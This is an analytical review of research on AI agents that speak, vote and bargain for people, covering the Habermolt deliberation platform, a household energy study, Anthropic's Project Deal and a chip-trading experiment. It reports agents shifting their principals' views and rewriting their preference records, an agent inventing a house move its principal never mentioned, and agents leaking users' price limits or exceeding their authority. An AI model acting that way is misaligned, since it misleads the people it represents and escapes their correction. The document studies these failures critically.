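Schulze's convention has a drawback here too, since a good statement that arrived late would start with every earlier agent counted against it. But the middle position strongly favors new statements when a group is divided. Suppose 50 agents rank A over B and 50 rank B over A. Putting a new statement D in the middle of all 100 rankings ties it with both, so if one new agent ranks D first, D beats each of them by 51 to 50.

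An agent can move D up or down the next time its timer goes off. However, Low and colleagues found exactly one ranking per agent in each discussion, which they cite as a sign that revision is rare. Many of these provisional positions may therefore have become permanent. Because agents are software, the platform could interrupt them to rank every new statement before it counts. Their users still wouldn't have judged the statement, but the votes would at least depend on the agents' information about those users.

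Placing new statements in the middle of rankings also weakens one of the Schulze method's advantages. Nobody can change which view wins under the method by adding near-copies of a statement, as long as voters rank the copies next to each other. On Habermolt, a reworded version of a statement that everyone had ranked last would enter in the middle of their rankings, while the original stayed at the bottom.

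The method does not protect against extra voters. Low and Duys acknowledge that someone could send in several agents, or push one towards a more extreme position to pull the result their way. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, measured how much such instructions can matter. In 6,000 discussions, five agents representing simulated people divided a budget between four priorities. The final budgets were scored from 0 to 100 on how similar they were to the one a given person wanted. They scored 75.0 when that person had an agent in the group and 68.8 when they did not. Telling the agent to be as uncooperative as possible, instead of as cooperative as possible, raised the score by about three points, and longer messages also raised it.

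Habermolt's agents don't talk to each other directly, and each casts one ranking no matter how much it writes, so these figures may not apply to them. But they read one another's opinions before writing statements, so a forceful opinion could affect what they propose.

### Whose opinions are they?

By May 2026, Habermolt had hosted 140 discussions, in which 159 agents had written 2,404 opinions. Low and colleagues had no direct measure of whether these opinions were faithful, so they measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were. They used cosine similarity, which represents the meaning of each text as a list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. Identical texts score 1.

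The 766 opinions that Habermolt's agents wrote autonomously had an average similarity of 0.745. The 33 that agents wrote after interviewing the user about the topic were more varied, with an average similarity of 0.649. In the most extreme discussion, 36 of 54 autonomous opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". All but one of the agents in that discussion had a memory that Low and colleagues class as substantial, but the threshold for that label was only 200 characters, or about two sentences.

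Agents with longer memories didn't write more distinctive opinions. The correlation between memory length and similarity to other opinions was +0.15, so their opinions were very slightly more alike. People with long profiles may be a less varied group. Even so, telling an agent more about oneself in general doesn't seem to have the same effect as answering its questions about the topic being discussed.

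Low and colleagues suspect that agents fall back on the language model's default view of a topic. Agents that people hosted elsewhere presumably used a wider range of models, but their 107 opinions were no more varied, at 0.747. That would make sense if different models have similar default views, and *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that models often give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions.

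But similarity scores can exaggerate agreement. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) examined pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same question, and found that 20 to 32% of the pairs scored above 0.8. Two texts about data privacy will be somewhat similar whatever positions they take. A score of 0.745 therefore can't show how much of the users' disagreement has disappeared, especially without a comparable score for opinions that users wrote themselves. People who sign up for a website of AI agents may also agree with each other more than most people do.

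The gap between 0.745 and 0.649 is better evidence, because agents wrote both sets of texts. It still rests on 33 opinions from users who chose to be interviewed, and they may have picked subjects on which they held unusual views. A fairer test would have the same people answer the same question through the timer, through a topic interview and in their own words. If the autonomous opinions were much more alike than the ones people wrote themselves, the model would be replacing its users' disagreements with its own opinion. The resident's wishes would then have little influence on the outcome, even if her agent's vote counted in full.

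### Statements that agents accept

Low and Duys had expected problems from letting the same agents write statements and vote on them, since an agent might write to win instead of expressing what its user believes. To check, the team compared Habermolt's winning statements in ten discussions with those from nine other methods. Some methods had a single model read all the opinions and write one statement. Others had a model write 15 candidates, which the agents then ranked.

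Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results. For representativeness, each judge read an agent's memory and opinion, then chose between the method's statement and a baseline statement written by a single model. For actionability, the judges scored statements from 1 (a pure principle) to 5 (something that reads like a draft law). The table shows the baseline and the three methods that did best on some combination of the two measures.

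| Method | Preferred to baseline (GPT judge) | Preferred to baseline (Claude judge) | Actionability (GPT judge) | Actionability (Claude judge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habermolt's own process | 62% | 93% | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| The same rankings, counted by a different rule | 57% | 88% | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| One model told to be specific | 26% | 87% | 3.9 | 2.9 |
| One model, baseline | 50% | 50% | 1.8 | 1.4 |

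Habermolt's process came out as the most representative, and the feared conflict of interest didn't appear. The methods in which a model wrote all the candidate statements and agents only ranked them did much worse. Changing the counting rule made little difference. Low and colleagues conclude that designers face a trade-off, because a statement that specifies who should do what by when will lose some supporters. Habermolt's winning statements score about 2 or less for actionability, the level of a general direction without specifics, even though the agents are instructed to rank vague statements low. Low and Duys compare the process to a popularity contest that favours bland statements nobody objects to.

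The size of the trade-off depends on the judge. Agents preferred the specific statement to the baseline only 26% of the time according to the GPT judge, but 87% of the time according to the Claude judge, almost as often as they preferred Habermolt's own winner. The Claude judge's figures suggest that a group could have a far more usable statement while losing very little support from agents.

No user took part in the judging. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, which shares an author with the Habermolt paper, compared ordinary language models with people who had written an opinion and then rated a summary. The models' ratings of representativeness correlated with the people's at about 0.30 to 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A weak judge can still rank methods correctly if its mistakes average out over many agents. But when two judges differ by 61 percentage points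 on the same statements, at least one is probably making the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

The judges also relied on each agent's memory and opinion to infer what its user would prefer. If an agent had misunderstood its user, a statement that matched the misunderstanding would count as representative. And if the agents' opinions were too similar, it would be easier to find a statement that suited them all. The 93% measures how well the winning statements fitted the agents' records of their users, so someone would still have to ask the users how well the statements represented their views.

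### Why so few users correct their agents

Of the 91 people whose Habermolt-hosted agents had submitted an opinion, only 8 had revised one. Low and colleagues treat this as a serious weakness because they rely on users to catch misrepresentation. But people might leave an opinion alone because they agree with it, because they don't care, or because they don't know it exists. If they read their agents' opinions and agreed, they would be like Pettit's rider, who leaves the reins slack because the horse is going where the rider wants.

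Low and Duys think indifference is important, because nobody bothers to check an agent if the outcome of the discussion won't change anything. Users may also not know what their agents did, since an agent can join many discussions in a week and the email leads with only one of its actions.

The platform could record who opens the email and reads the opinion, since someone who has never seen what her agent wrote can't have approved it. To learn whether users who do read the opinion agree with it, the platform could ask a random sample of users a question their agents had already answered, before showing them the agents' answers. Users whose answers matched their agents' would have good reason to leave the opinion alone. If many users disagreed with an opinion they had read and left unchanged, that would suggest indifference. To confirm this, the platform could arrange for an organisation to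 act on the results of some discussions, chosen at random, and see whether users in those discussions made more corrections.

It matters that users answer before they see the agent's version. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026), 50 professional analysts worked on a statistical problem with an AI agent. Unknown to the analysts, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour on each of several judgement calls. They went with the agent's choice on 86% of the analytical decisions. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though 77% repeated its arguments when asked to justify their choices. A Habermolt user who approves her agent's opinion may likewise be agreeing with something she didn't think until she read it, although people may hold political opinions more firmly than a choice of statistical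 method.

Low and colleagues examined 12 exchanges in which a user told an agent what was wrong with its opinion. Nine ended with a saved revision, and in the other three the user gave up. In one of those three, the user objected that central planning had failed in the Soviet Union. The agent conceded this in its new version but still argued for a world government. A user like her would count as someone who never revised an opinion, even though she cared about it and was unhappy with it.

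In these exchanges, users complained that the agent had overstated their view, left out a second position they also held, or written in jargon. One user changed a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. About half the exchanges followed a special email about actions the team had picked out as risky, so they are weak evidence of how often agents make such mistakes. But the agents' instructions were to leave out hedges and the other side of the argument, and users then spent their time putting these back. That looks like a fault in the platform's rules, which users can't change for Habermolt-hosted agents, even though they can edit their own opinions.

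When a user does correct an opinion, her agent usually updates its memory, which improves what it writes from then on, but its earlier opinions in other discussions stay the same. If the resident discovered in June that her agent had been leaving out the pharmacy since March, she would have to find every discussion about streets, parking and buses and correct each opinion herself, which would take longer if her agent had joined many of them.

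Low and colleagues propose splitting the memory into separate entries so that the platform can trace which opinions each entry affected. They would also ask users whether the agent made a mistake or the user has changed their mind, because the answer affects what should happen to old opinions. A mistake was never the resident's view and ought to be removed everywhere. But if she changed her mind in June, the opinion her agent gave in March was accurate at the time, and she might reasonably want to leave it on record.

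### What absent users miss

The builders' main defence is that most people would otherwise have no voice. A tenants' committee decides on a rent increase, or an online community rewrites its rules, and the people affected find out afterwards. Low and Duys say they want agents for cases where "the door has stayed shut" because bringing people together costs too much, not to replace anyone who already takes part.

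Many supporters of deliberation object that it is supposed to change the people who take part, who learn facts, hear from people unlike themselves and sometimes change their minds. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026), in *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, argue that citizens' assemblies build abilities that people keep only through practice. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens' capacities to deliberate?* makes the same case and warns that too much automation could remove the "productive friction" that makes the process valuable. Low and Duys agree that much of the value lies in the process, and that people's skills may decay if agents do the arguing. They also accept that predicting what someone would prefer falls far short of having a mandate to act for her.

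Habermolt can't yet show whether its users' views change. A user might read the winning statement and reconsider, but if she later edits her opinion, the platform can't determine whether the cause was the statement, something else she read or the passing of time.

Anthis and colleagues studied a similar system. Each of 746 Americans helped to divide budgets for AI policy in three ways, on different topics. They joined a discussion with four AI agents directly, had an agent interview them briefly and then speak for them, and gave their views to a single model that wrote the budget alone. Their own preferred budgets moved by an average of 15.4 percentage points when they took part directly and 13.9 when an agent represented them, a small but statistically significant difference.

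The study offers only limited evidence that people lose little by sending an agent. It had no group that just answered the same question twice, so some of the movement in both figures may come from people answering slightly differently the second time. The participants were also taking part in an experiment and rated the discussion as it went along, which requires far more attention than a weekly email. And the people who spoke for themselves were talking to AI agents, so they had no chance to be moved by another person's experience, which is a large part of what happens in a citizens' assembly.

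The same participants rated their satisfaction with direct discussion at 7.6 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.9 for being represented by agents and 6.1 for the single model. On a longer questionnaire, representation closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their accuracy ratings explained almost none of the satisfaction they lost by not speaking for themselves. A more faithful agent might not have helped the participant who felt that the agent had been "steamrolled", or another who reported having "no agency" in the discussion.

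How much a person loses depends on what she would have done without the agent. If she used to go to meetings and stops because her agent can go, she loses practice in arguing with her neighbours, which she wouldn't have had anyway if nobody would ever have invited her. Organisers might also stop inviting people once they can say that everyone's agent attended. Nobody has yet measured either effect.

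The topic interview partly answers the objection, because it makes the person think about the question before her agent speaks, and the opinions that follow are more varied. But it also takes up the time that the timer was meant to save. By May 2026, Habermolt's agents had written about 23 opinions on their own for every one they had written after such an interview.

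## A household energy study in which people checked their own agents

Few Habermolt users corrected their agents, so the platform's data can't show how well people do when they try. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026), Michael Fell of University College London studied twelve people in the UK who did try. Fell chose household energy because agents may soon pick people's tariffs and run their appliances, and because few people have firm views about it. One participant was happy to leave these decisions to an agent, saying "I cannot get my head around energy tariffs".

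Each participant filled in a questionnaire about their values, personality and home. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 turned the answers into a written description of the person, which served as the agent's preference record. In an online interview of up to an hour, participants corrected the description and added to it. One woman wanted her agent to take into account that she would "rather be cold and have beautiful windows".

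Participants then tested the agent on two or three scenarios. In one, they had to decide whether a supplier should be allowed to offer a third off the annual bill to households that accepted a winter evening electricity limit too low to run a cooker or kettle. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the agent's. If the two answers were too far apart, the model used the participant's comments to revise the description, and the agent tried again if there was time.

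Participants later completed a survey with five new scenarios, set in 2035, and Fell separately asked their agents the same questions. The participants didn't see how their agents answered.

### How the agents' answers differed

Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that the final version of their agent did a good job of representing their preferences. One somewhat agreed and one strongly disagreed. On the new questions, however, agreement between agent and person ranged from full to almost none, even when measured only by whether they took the same side.

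As a group, the agents also answered differently from the participants. Participants sometimes chose "neither support nor oppose", which the agents never did, and the agents were more likely to give strong answers. In one scenario, a school offered its neighbours cheap solar power but asked them to accept a smaller discount to help fund its summer activities. The discounts participants requested varied widely, while the agents' requests clustered around the middle of the scale.

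Agents argued from general principles such as choice and transparency, while people argued from their own circumstances or a particular situation. One participant opposed a plan to let suppliers control when poorer households' heating came on, because a sick child might not be able to get warm. The participant's agent supported the plan, provided there were "strong transparency and safeguards".

Another proposal would slow all electric car charging by 25% whenever forecasts showed a week or more of low renewable generation. Whenever a person and their agent took opposite sides, the agent supported the proposal and the person opposed it. People worried about needing the car urgently, while agents focused on the benefits to the grid. The interviews hadn't covered car charging, and none of the twelve participants reported having an electric car, so the agents had little relevant information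 and the participants were also imagining the problem.

This one-sided result is partly related to the clustering. If nearly all the agents support a proposal, nearly everyone who disagrees with their agent will be someone who opposes it. But the effect on a vote is the same whether the agents lean one way because they misread their principals or because they all give much the same answer. As the example of the hundred residents showed, errors in one direction can reverse a result.

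Twelve people are too few to show how common any of this is, as Fell says, and another model might have behaved differently. But larger studies have found similar results. Peng, Gui and colleagues (*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, 2025) built agents from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the agents' answers with the same people's answers on 164 new measures. The agents' answers were 74.8% accurate on average, compared with 73.4% for a model that knew nothing about the person. The average correlation between people's answers and their agents' was only 0.20.

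An agent can look accurate by giving the average answer to each question. Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, therefore examined how far each person departed from the average. Predicting the average answer for everyone beat the language models on all four datasets they tested, including that of Peng and colleagues. This fits Fell's observation that agents did best on questions where people agreed with one another, which is where knowing the individual matters least.

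### No fixed answer to compare with

People can answer the same question differently from one week to the next, particularly if they have never thought about it before. Some of the disagreement in Fell's survey may therefore come from participants changing their minds, and their survey answers can't be treated as the true ones. Fell didn't ask them the same questions twice, which would have shown how often their answers changed.

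Ahn and colleagues had data from people who answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. About 61% of the variation in how people departed from the average was stable. Most of the stable part was specific to the question, like one person's unusual dislike of coriander, rather than a general habit of giving high or low answers. The language model recovered about a tenth of this question-specific part, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58%. On ten questions about support for policies, the model recovered about a quarter. Views on unfamiliar energy schemes may be less stable than the answers in that survey, but people changing their minds is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

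Changeability also wouldn't explain why the agents never chose "neither". Their instructions wouldn't explain it either, at least in the interviews, where the prompt told the model to include hesitations and contradictions if the person thought that way, whereas Habermolt's agents were told to leave hedges out. Even so, when a woman called her view of the budget tariff a "50/50 grey area", her agent said the tariff should be allowed as long as people understood it and could opt out.

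Language models may have a more general difficulty with questions that a person's known preferences don't answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models people's rankings of single items and asked which of two bundles a person would prefer. When the rankings didn't determine the answer, the models almost always chose the bundle with the person's favourite item, even if it contained only that item and the other contained 20. They rarely labelled this as an assumption. An agent that does the same in a vote would record an undecided person as a supporter or an opponent.

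### The "overtrust engine"

Fell argues that helping to design the agents made people trust them more while hiding the faults the agents shared. He calls this an "overtrust engine" with four parts.

Participants saw only a few tests, and most ended well because either the agent's answer was close to their own or they could improve the description and try again. By the end, they had seen their agent succeed on questions they had just helped it with, which is weak evidence that it would succeed on new ones. One participant opposed a social tariff, a discount on energy for people on low incomes, and the model added this to the description. The addition corrected the agent's answer to that question, but it also led the agent to oppose a different kind of social tariff in the survey, on which the participant was neutral.

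The Barnum effect is people's tendency to accept a general statement as a personal one when told it is about them. The psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated it in a classroom in 1949, and it helps explain why horoscopes seem accurate. *Divination by Prompt* (2026), a study of people in China who use chatbots for fortune-telling, describes how users match a model's general statements to the details of their own lives. Fell published a fictional description to show the style, in which a man is said to be "combining an interest in independence with a preference for stability", which would suit almost anyone. Fell's participants had also watched the model take in their corrections, so they had good reason to think everything it wrote was about them.

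People also tend to value things more if they helped to make them, which psychologists call the IKEA effect. *Vibe Interventions* (2026) distinguishes feeling that something is one's own from feeling in control of it, and a person can feel ownership without feeling in control. Some respondents in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026) felt they had shaped a chatbot into "their AI", and the study examines whether their methods were as unusual as they believed. Someone who has spent an hour improving an agent may want it to do well, and remember its successes better than its failures.

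Finally, people like to look good, to themselves as well as to others. One participant wanted social tariffs to be cheaper at certain times of day, partly to discourage people from watching television all day. The agent pointed out how hard it can be for households to change when they use power. The participant agreed, and said the agent had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". Models can add to the problem because they also tend to give socially approved answers, according to *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025). But several of Fell's participants toned down flattering descriptions, including a man who doubted that he was as environmentally responsible as his agent said.

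These explanations are plausible, but the study can't show how much each contributed, or whether taking part raised trust at all. Everyone helped design their agent, so the study had no comparison group. Participants may also have reported more trust out of politeness to the researcher, who had just spent an hour working with them. A fairer test would give half the participants a finished agent and have the other half help design theirs, then compare both groups' trust with their agents' accuracy on new questions. To measure the Barnum effect, researchers could show people answers from their own agent and a stranger's, side by side, and ask which set was theirs.

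### A bias that no single person can see

Suppose twenty residents each check how their agent voted on a parking charge. Twelve find that the vote was right. The other eight opposed the charge but find that their agents voted for it. Each of the eight sees one mistake, which could easily be bad luck rather than bias. Only someone who looks at all twenty results can see that every error added a vote for the charge.

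Clustering is even harder to notice from one agent, because an answer in the middle of the scale is reasonable for one person. It becomes suspicious only when the agents of a group of people with different views all give it. More careful checking by each user wouldn't solve this. Fell could see the patterns because he had all twelve pairs of answers, and on a public platform usually only the company that runs it would have the full set.

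Agents don't always make people more alike. In *The Basic B\*\*\*\* Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) had a model choose between pages that 1,000 Facebook users already followed. It favoured the more popular pages, though only very slightly when it had information about the user. In a second experiment, with films, books and podcasts, personalised agents made more unusual choices than the people themselves. But in both experiments, the agents narrowed the range of choices for each person. A user could in principle notice this narrowing without seeing anyone else's agent, but only by looking back over many choices.

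### When people adopt their agent's answer

In Fell's interviews, people sometimes preferred the agent's answer to their own, and some changed their minds to match it. This makes it harder to measure whether an agent is faithful. A score based only on how well the agent's answers match the person's will rise whether the agent, the person or both change, so an agent could get a perfect score by persuading the person to agree with it.

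Some of these changes look like learning. One man had said he was against automated control of appliances. After reading his agent's answer, he realised that his objection was to control by an outside company, and that he would be happy to manage his own usage with smart controls. The agent's distinction helped him say more exactly what he already cared about. The change in the participant who had complained about people watching television is harder to classify. The agent made a fair point about other households, but the participant went on to describe the new answer as what they had wanted all along.

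People can readily accept an opinion as their own when it is presented to them as theirs. *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment during the 2010 Swedish election campaign. The researchers secretly altered voters' answers to a political questionnaire, then asked the voters to explain the altered answers. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers and often gave well-informed arguments for the rest. Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the side the false answers favoured, compared with about 2 points in a control group.

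A later study in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017), found no change in voting intentions. Participants were also less confident about altered answers, even when they hadn't noticed the change. *Depolarizing American voters* found an effect in the United States, but claims only that it lasts "at least momentarily". Unfamiliar material may make swaps harder to notice. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of chatbot responses, then showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps.

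Fell did not deceive his participants, who had given their own answers minutes earlier and knew which answers came from the agent. Habermolt users who read the weekly email, however, may have no earlier answer of their own to compare with their agent's.

Suggestions can change people's views even when they aren't presented as the reader's own views. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* describes two experiments with 2,582 people, in which an assistant offered slanted ways to finish sentences about subjects such as the death penalty. Science News, in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, reports that users' views moved almost half a point on a five-point scale in the direction of the bias, including the views of people who accepted none of the suggestions. Warnings about the bias didn't help. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that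 this happens because people who write with such an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen.

Mor Naaman, one of the researchers behind the experiments, writes down his own thoughts before he uses AI. That is a sensible precaution, but some of Fell's participants changed their minds even though they had also answered first. Answering first does leave a record of what a person thought, so she and others can at least see that her view had changed.

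Whether the resident has learned something depends on why she changed her mind. If she drops her objection to a road closure because her agent shows her that ambulances can get through, she has learned a fact she can check, and she would have changed her mind if a neighbour had told her instead. But suppose the agent tells her that, as someone who values community, she supports a car-free street, and she agrees because it sounds like her. She might also have agreed if it had told her, just as fluently, that someone who values independence would want to keep the street open. If so, the agent has set the preference it then reports.

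A platform could test for this by randomly assigning agents to argue for or against a proposal, with participants' permission, and asking people for their own views a few weeks later. If people adopted whichever side their agent had argued, their later answers would be poor evidence that the agent represented them. If they changed their views only when the argument concerned something they had already said they cared about, that would look much more like learning. Finding that everyone had moved the same way wouldn't rule out learning, because people who learn the same fact often change their views in the same direction.

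An agent that persuades its principal can write the new view into her preference record and act on it in later decisions. Friends, newspapers and canvassers also change what people want, and we still consider those people's votes their own, but they don't record a voter's preferences for her or fill in her ballot. If thousands of people have agents built on the same model, that model may also be shifting all their views in the same direction.

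## Agents that bargain for people

Fell could find his agents' mistakes only by asking people the same questions and comparing the answers. Bargaining gives researchers another measure, because they can have two agents each try to sell the same bicycle and compare the prices. Businesses already use agents to bargain. According to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Walmart began using Pactum's software in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff could not have handled one by one.

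### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in which Claude, the company's language model, traded the belongings of 69 employees at its San Francisco office. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they wanted to buy, the prices they had in mind and how their agent should behave. Anthropic turned each person's answers into instructions for their agent and gave the agent $100 to spend. Participants later received a gift card for $100 plus their earnings and minus their spending.

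The agents traded on Slack, an office messaging service, where a program called on them in random order to advertise an item, make an offer or close a deal. Once trading started, nobody could intervene, and the agents never asked the people they represented to approve a sale. Anthropic says in a footnote that it doesn't think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

The company ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. People would exchange goods based on only one of the markets, in which every agent used Opus. They didn't learn which market it was, or that the models differed, until they had rated the results of all four.

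The real market had more than 500 items on offer, and agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. People then met to hand over the goods. Most said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes the model, so they were probably more willing than most people to let it spend their money. They were also trading with colleagues, so the agents had little need to guard against cheats.

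### What a weaker agent costs

In the two mixed markets, people were randomly assigned a model, so the difference in results is good evidence of the model's effect.

| Measure | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
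| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 points higher | 0.378 |

A few dollars is a lot when the median price is $12. In one case, a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bike for $38, while an Opus agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. Across the four markets, the average participant took part in between five and six deals, so a person with the weaker model would have lost roughly $12 to $15 on prices and missed about two deals.

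The price estimates are less reliable than the difference in the number of deals, because the agents chose whom to trade with. Anthropic notes that if Opus agents were better at finding good opportunities, the estimates might overstate how much better they haggled. Anthropic also reports a larger gap, with prices averaging $24.18 when an Opus agent sold to a Haiku agent and $18.63 when Opus agents traded with each other. But those averages cover different goods, so some of the gap may come from what people were selling.

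*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in a simulation in which nine models haggled over real products such as cars and electronics. Stronger models got better prices both as buyers and as sellers, but the seller's model mattered far more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model altered the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when the weakest model was selling, while changing the seller's model altered it by up to 14.9 points when the weakest model was buying. Project Deal found almost equal effects for the two roles. If the simulation is closer to ordinary shopping, though, a customer who paid for the best available agent would gain little against a shop that also had a good one.

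Besides the risk over prices, an agent may accept a deal that leaves its own side worse off. In a simulation of supply contracts, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that less capable models were less reliable at refusing such deals.

### Losses that nobody notices

Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant an even deal and each end meant the deal was unfair to one side. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Overall, people didn't see a difference between the models, though some deals could have been unfair to one side and some to the other.

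The participants also ranked the four sets of goods they would have ended up with. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku got them. With so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer the Opus result for it to be statistically significant, so the survey doesn't rule out that many people could tell the difference. Someone could also sensibly prefer the Haiku result, for example if it got them a book they really wanted for three dollars more.

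Still, these people had far more information than an ordinary user. They saw four versions of the same week side by side, while someone who sends an agent into a real market sees only one. In a real market, the bike's owner would have learned that it sold for $38, a believable price for a broken bike, and would never have heard about the $65.

People can correct an agent only if they notice that something is wrong. A principal who knows what she wanted sold can see that her agent sold the wrong item. To see that it sold the right item too cheaply, she would have to compare the sale with one that never happened. A right to reject deals would have been of little use to the bike's owner, because she had no reason to reject this one. Her influence was also limited, since she wanted the same thing in both markets and the model randomly assigned to her agent still made a difference of $27.

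Outside an experiment, money will often decide who gets the stronger model. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) lists two remedies that supporters of agent markets have suggested: a basic agent for everyone, and credentials that would let agents deal only with others of similar ability. A basic agent would improve the worst results but leave a gap between people who use it and people who pay for a better one. Sorting agents by ability would protect users of weak agents but cut them off from some people who have what they want to buy. Splitting Project Deal's market in half would have left each person with about 34 others to trade with.

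The same paper points out that people are already at a disadvantage when they deal with large online platforms, and that agents could reduce it. Someone who now pays whatever price a website sets might do better with a mediocre agent than with none. That is a fair argument for having agents, but users would still need a way to find out how well theirs had performed. A market's operator could re-run a sample of negotiations with another model and tell users how the results differed.

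### What people's instructions changed

Some participants wanted their agents to be gentle. One explained that he would be dealing with coworkers and wanted to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". Another participant told his agent to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Instructions to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold, what they sold for or what buyers paid.

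Telling an agent to be tough added little or nothing to the sale price. Aggressive sellers' items sold for about $6 more, but these sellers had also asked for about $26 more on average in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the difference shrank to around $1. So these sellers did influence the result, but by naming a higher price. The agents could follow instructions about style very closely. One man asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent advertised a toy dog while gazing "wistfully at the sunset".

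Participants chose their own instructions, so those who asked for toughness may have differed from the others in ways that affected their sales. Anthropic avoided this problem in *Project Swap* (2026), a sequel in which employees at six offices exchanged books, by re-running each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model again made more difference than the instructions to how well agents negotiated.

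*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra, 2025) presents contrary evidence. Results varied systematically with who had designed the agent, and the designer's gender and personality helped to predict them, even though the agents had no information about either. The paper calls the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency". In Project Deal, Claude drew out everyone's wishes in the same kind of interview, which may have evened out differences in this skill. If so, the two findings are compatible, and an interview could help people who are bad at writing instructions, though it would not reduce the difference between models.

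Instructions can also have unintended effects. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, buyers' agents had instructions to get the lowest possible price, but they settled for smaller discounts on the same products when their users had set higher budgets. A user who sets a high budget to give her agent room to negotiate might therefore pay more.

Agents can also give away a person's limit. The cowboy's agent advertised for a bicycle by saying it had "up to $100" for the right one. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) took an otherwise careful program and added one sentence to its messages that revealed the user's limit. Every deal the program made then settled at exactly that limit, although Liu's simulated opponents were better at exploiting such slips than today's models usually are. When 17 language models took the same test, 48% of the agreements they reached broke at least one duty that an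 agent owes its principal, such as keeping secrets or asking before exceeding its authority.

### The second snowboard

One participant in Project Deal arrived to collect his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Anthropic describes this as an uncannily accurate reading of his taste, and in a sense it was. The agent had inferred what he liked from a short conversation, but it had no information about what he already owned. He could have prevented the purchase by glancing at the offer.

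Project Swap measured this kind of ignorance. Participants ranked ten books, and after a chat of about five minutes, their agents ranked the same books for them. Agents and participants agreed on which of two books ranked higher 61% of the time. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but guessing would be right half the time. The agents traded well with the information they had, and the market fell short of what it could have achieved mostly because they knew too little about the people they represented.

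An agent that lacks information may also make some up. One participant in Project Deal offered colleagues a free day with her dog, and another person's agent replied that life had been busy because of "moving into my new place". Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human chatting online. The outing went ahead and did no harm, but the agent had told a colleague about a move that its principal had never mentioned.

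### Adviser, coach or delegate

Nobody in Project Deal could intervene, so the experiment can't show whether people would have done better if they had made some of the decisions themselves. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gave 243 people Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three forms that left them with different amounts of control.

They played in groups of three, trading coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, and players knew only their own values. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the software picked one of them at random to make the trade. Each game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on how much the value of their chips had grown.

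Everyone played three games, in random order, with a different form of help in each. The adviser recommended a move and explained it, and the player could follow the advice, change it or ignore it. The coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The delegate made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but couldn't change or veto the move. Players decided on every turn whether to use the help, and the others in the group didn't know when they used it.

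Zhu and colleagues scored each group by dividing its gains by the largest gains possible in its game. Groups without AI had averaged 0.537 in an earlier study, while copies of the agent playing one another scored 0.595.

| Form of help | Share of offers made with it | Players who would choose it again | Change in group score compared with no AI | p-value, corrected for three comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
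| Adviser | 55% | 44% | +0.006 | 1.00 |
| Coach | 43% | 15% | +0.026 | 1.00 |
| Delegate | 49% | 19% | +0.084 | 0.10 |

The remaining 21% of players said they would choose no help. One of them wrote, "I don't trust AI bots". One player liked the adviser because "I still have full control", and another chose the delegate because they preferred "that someone else make the decision".

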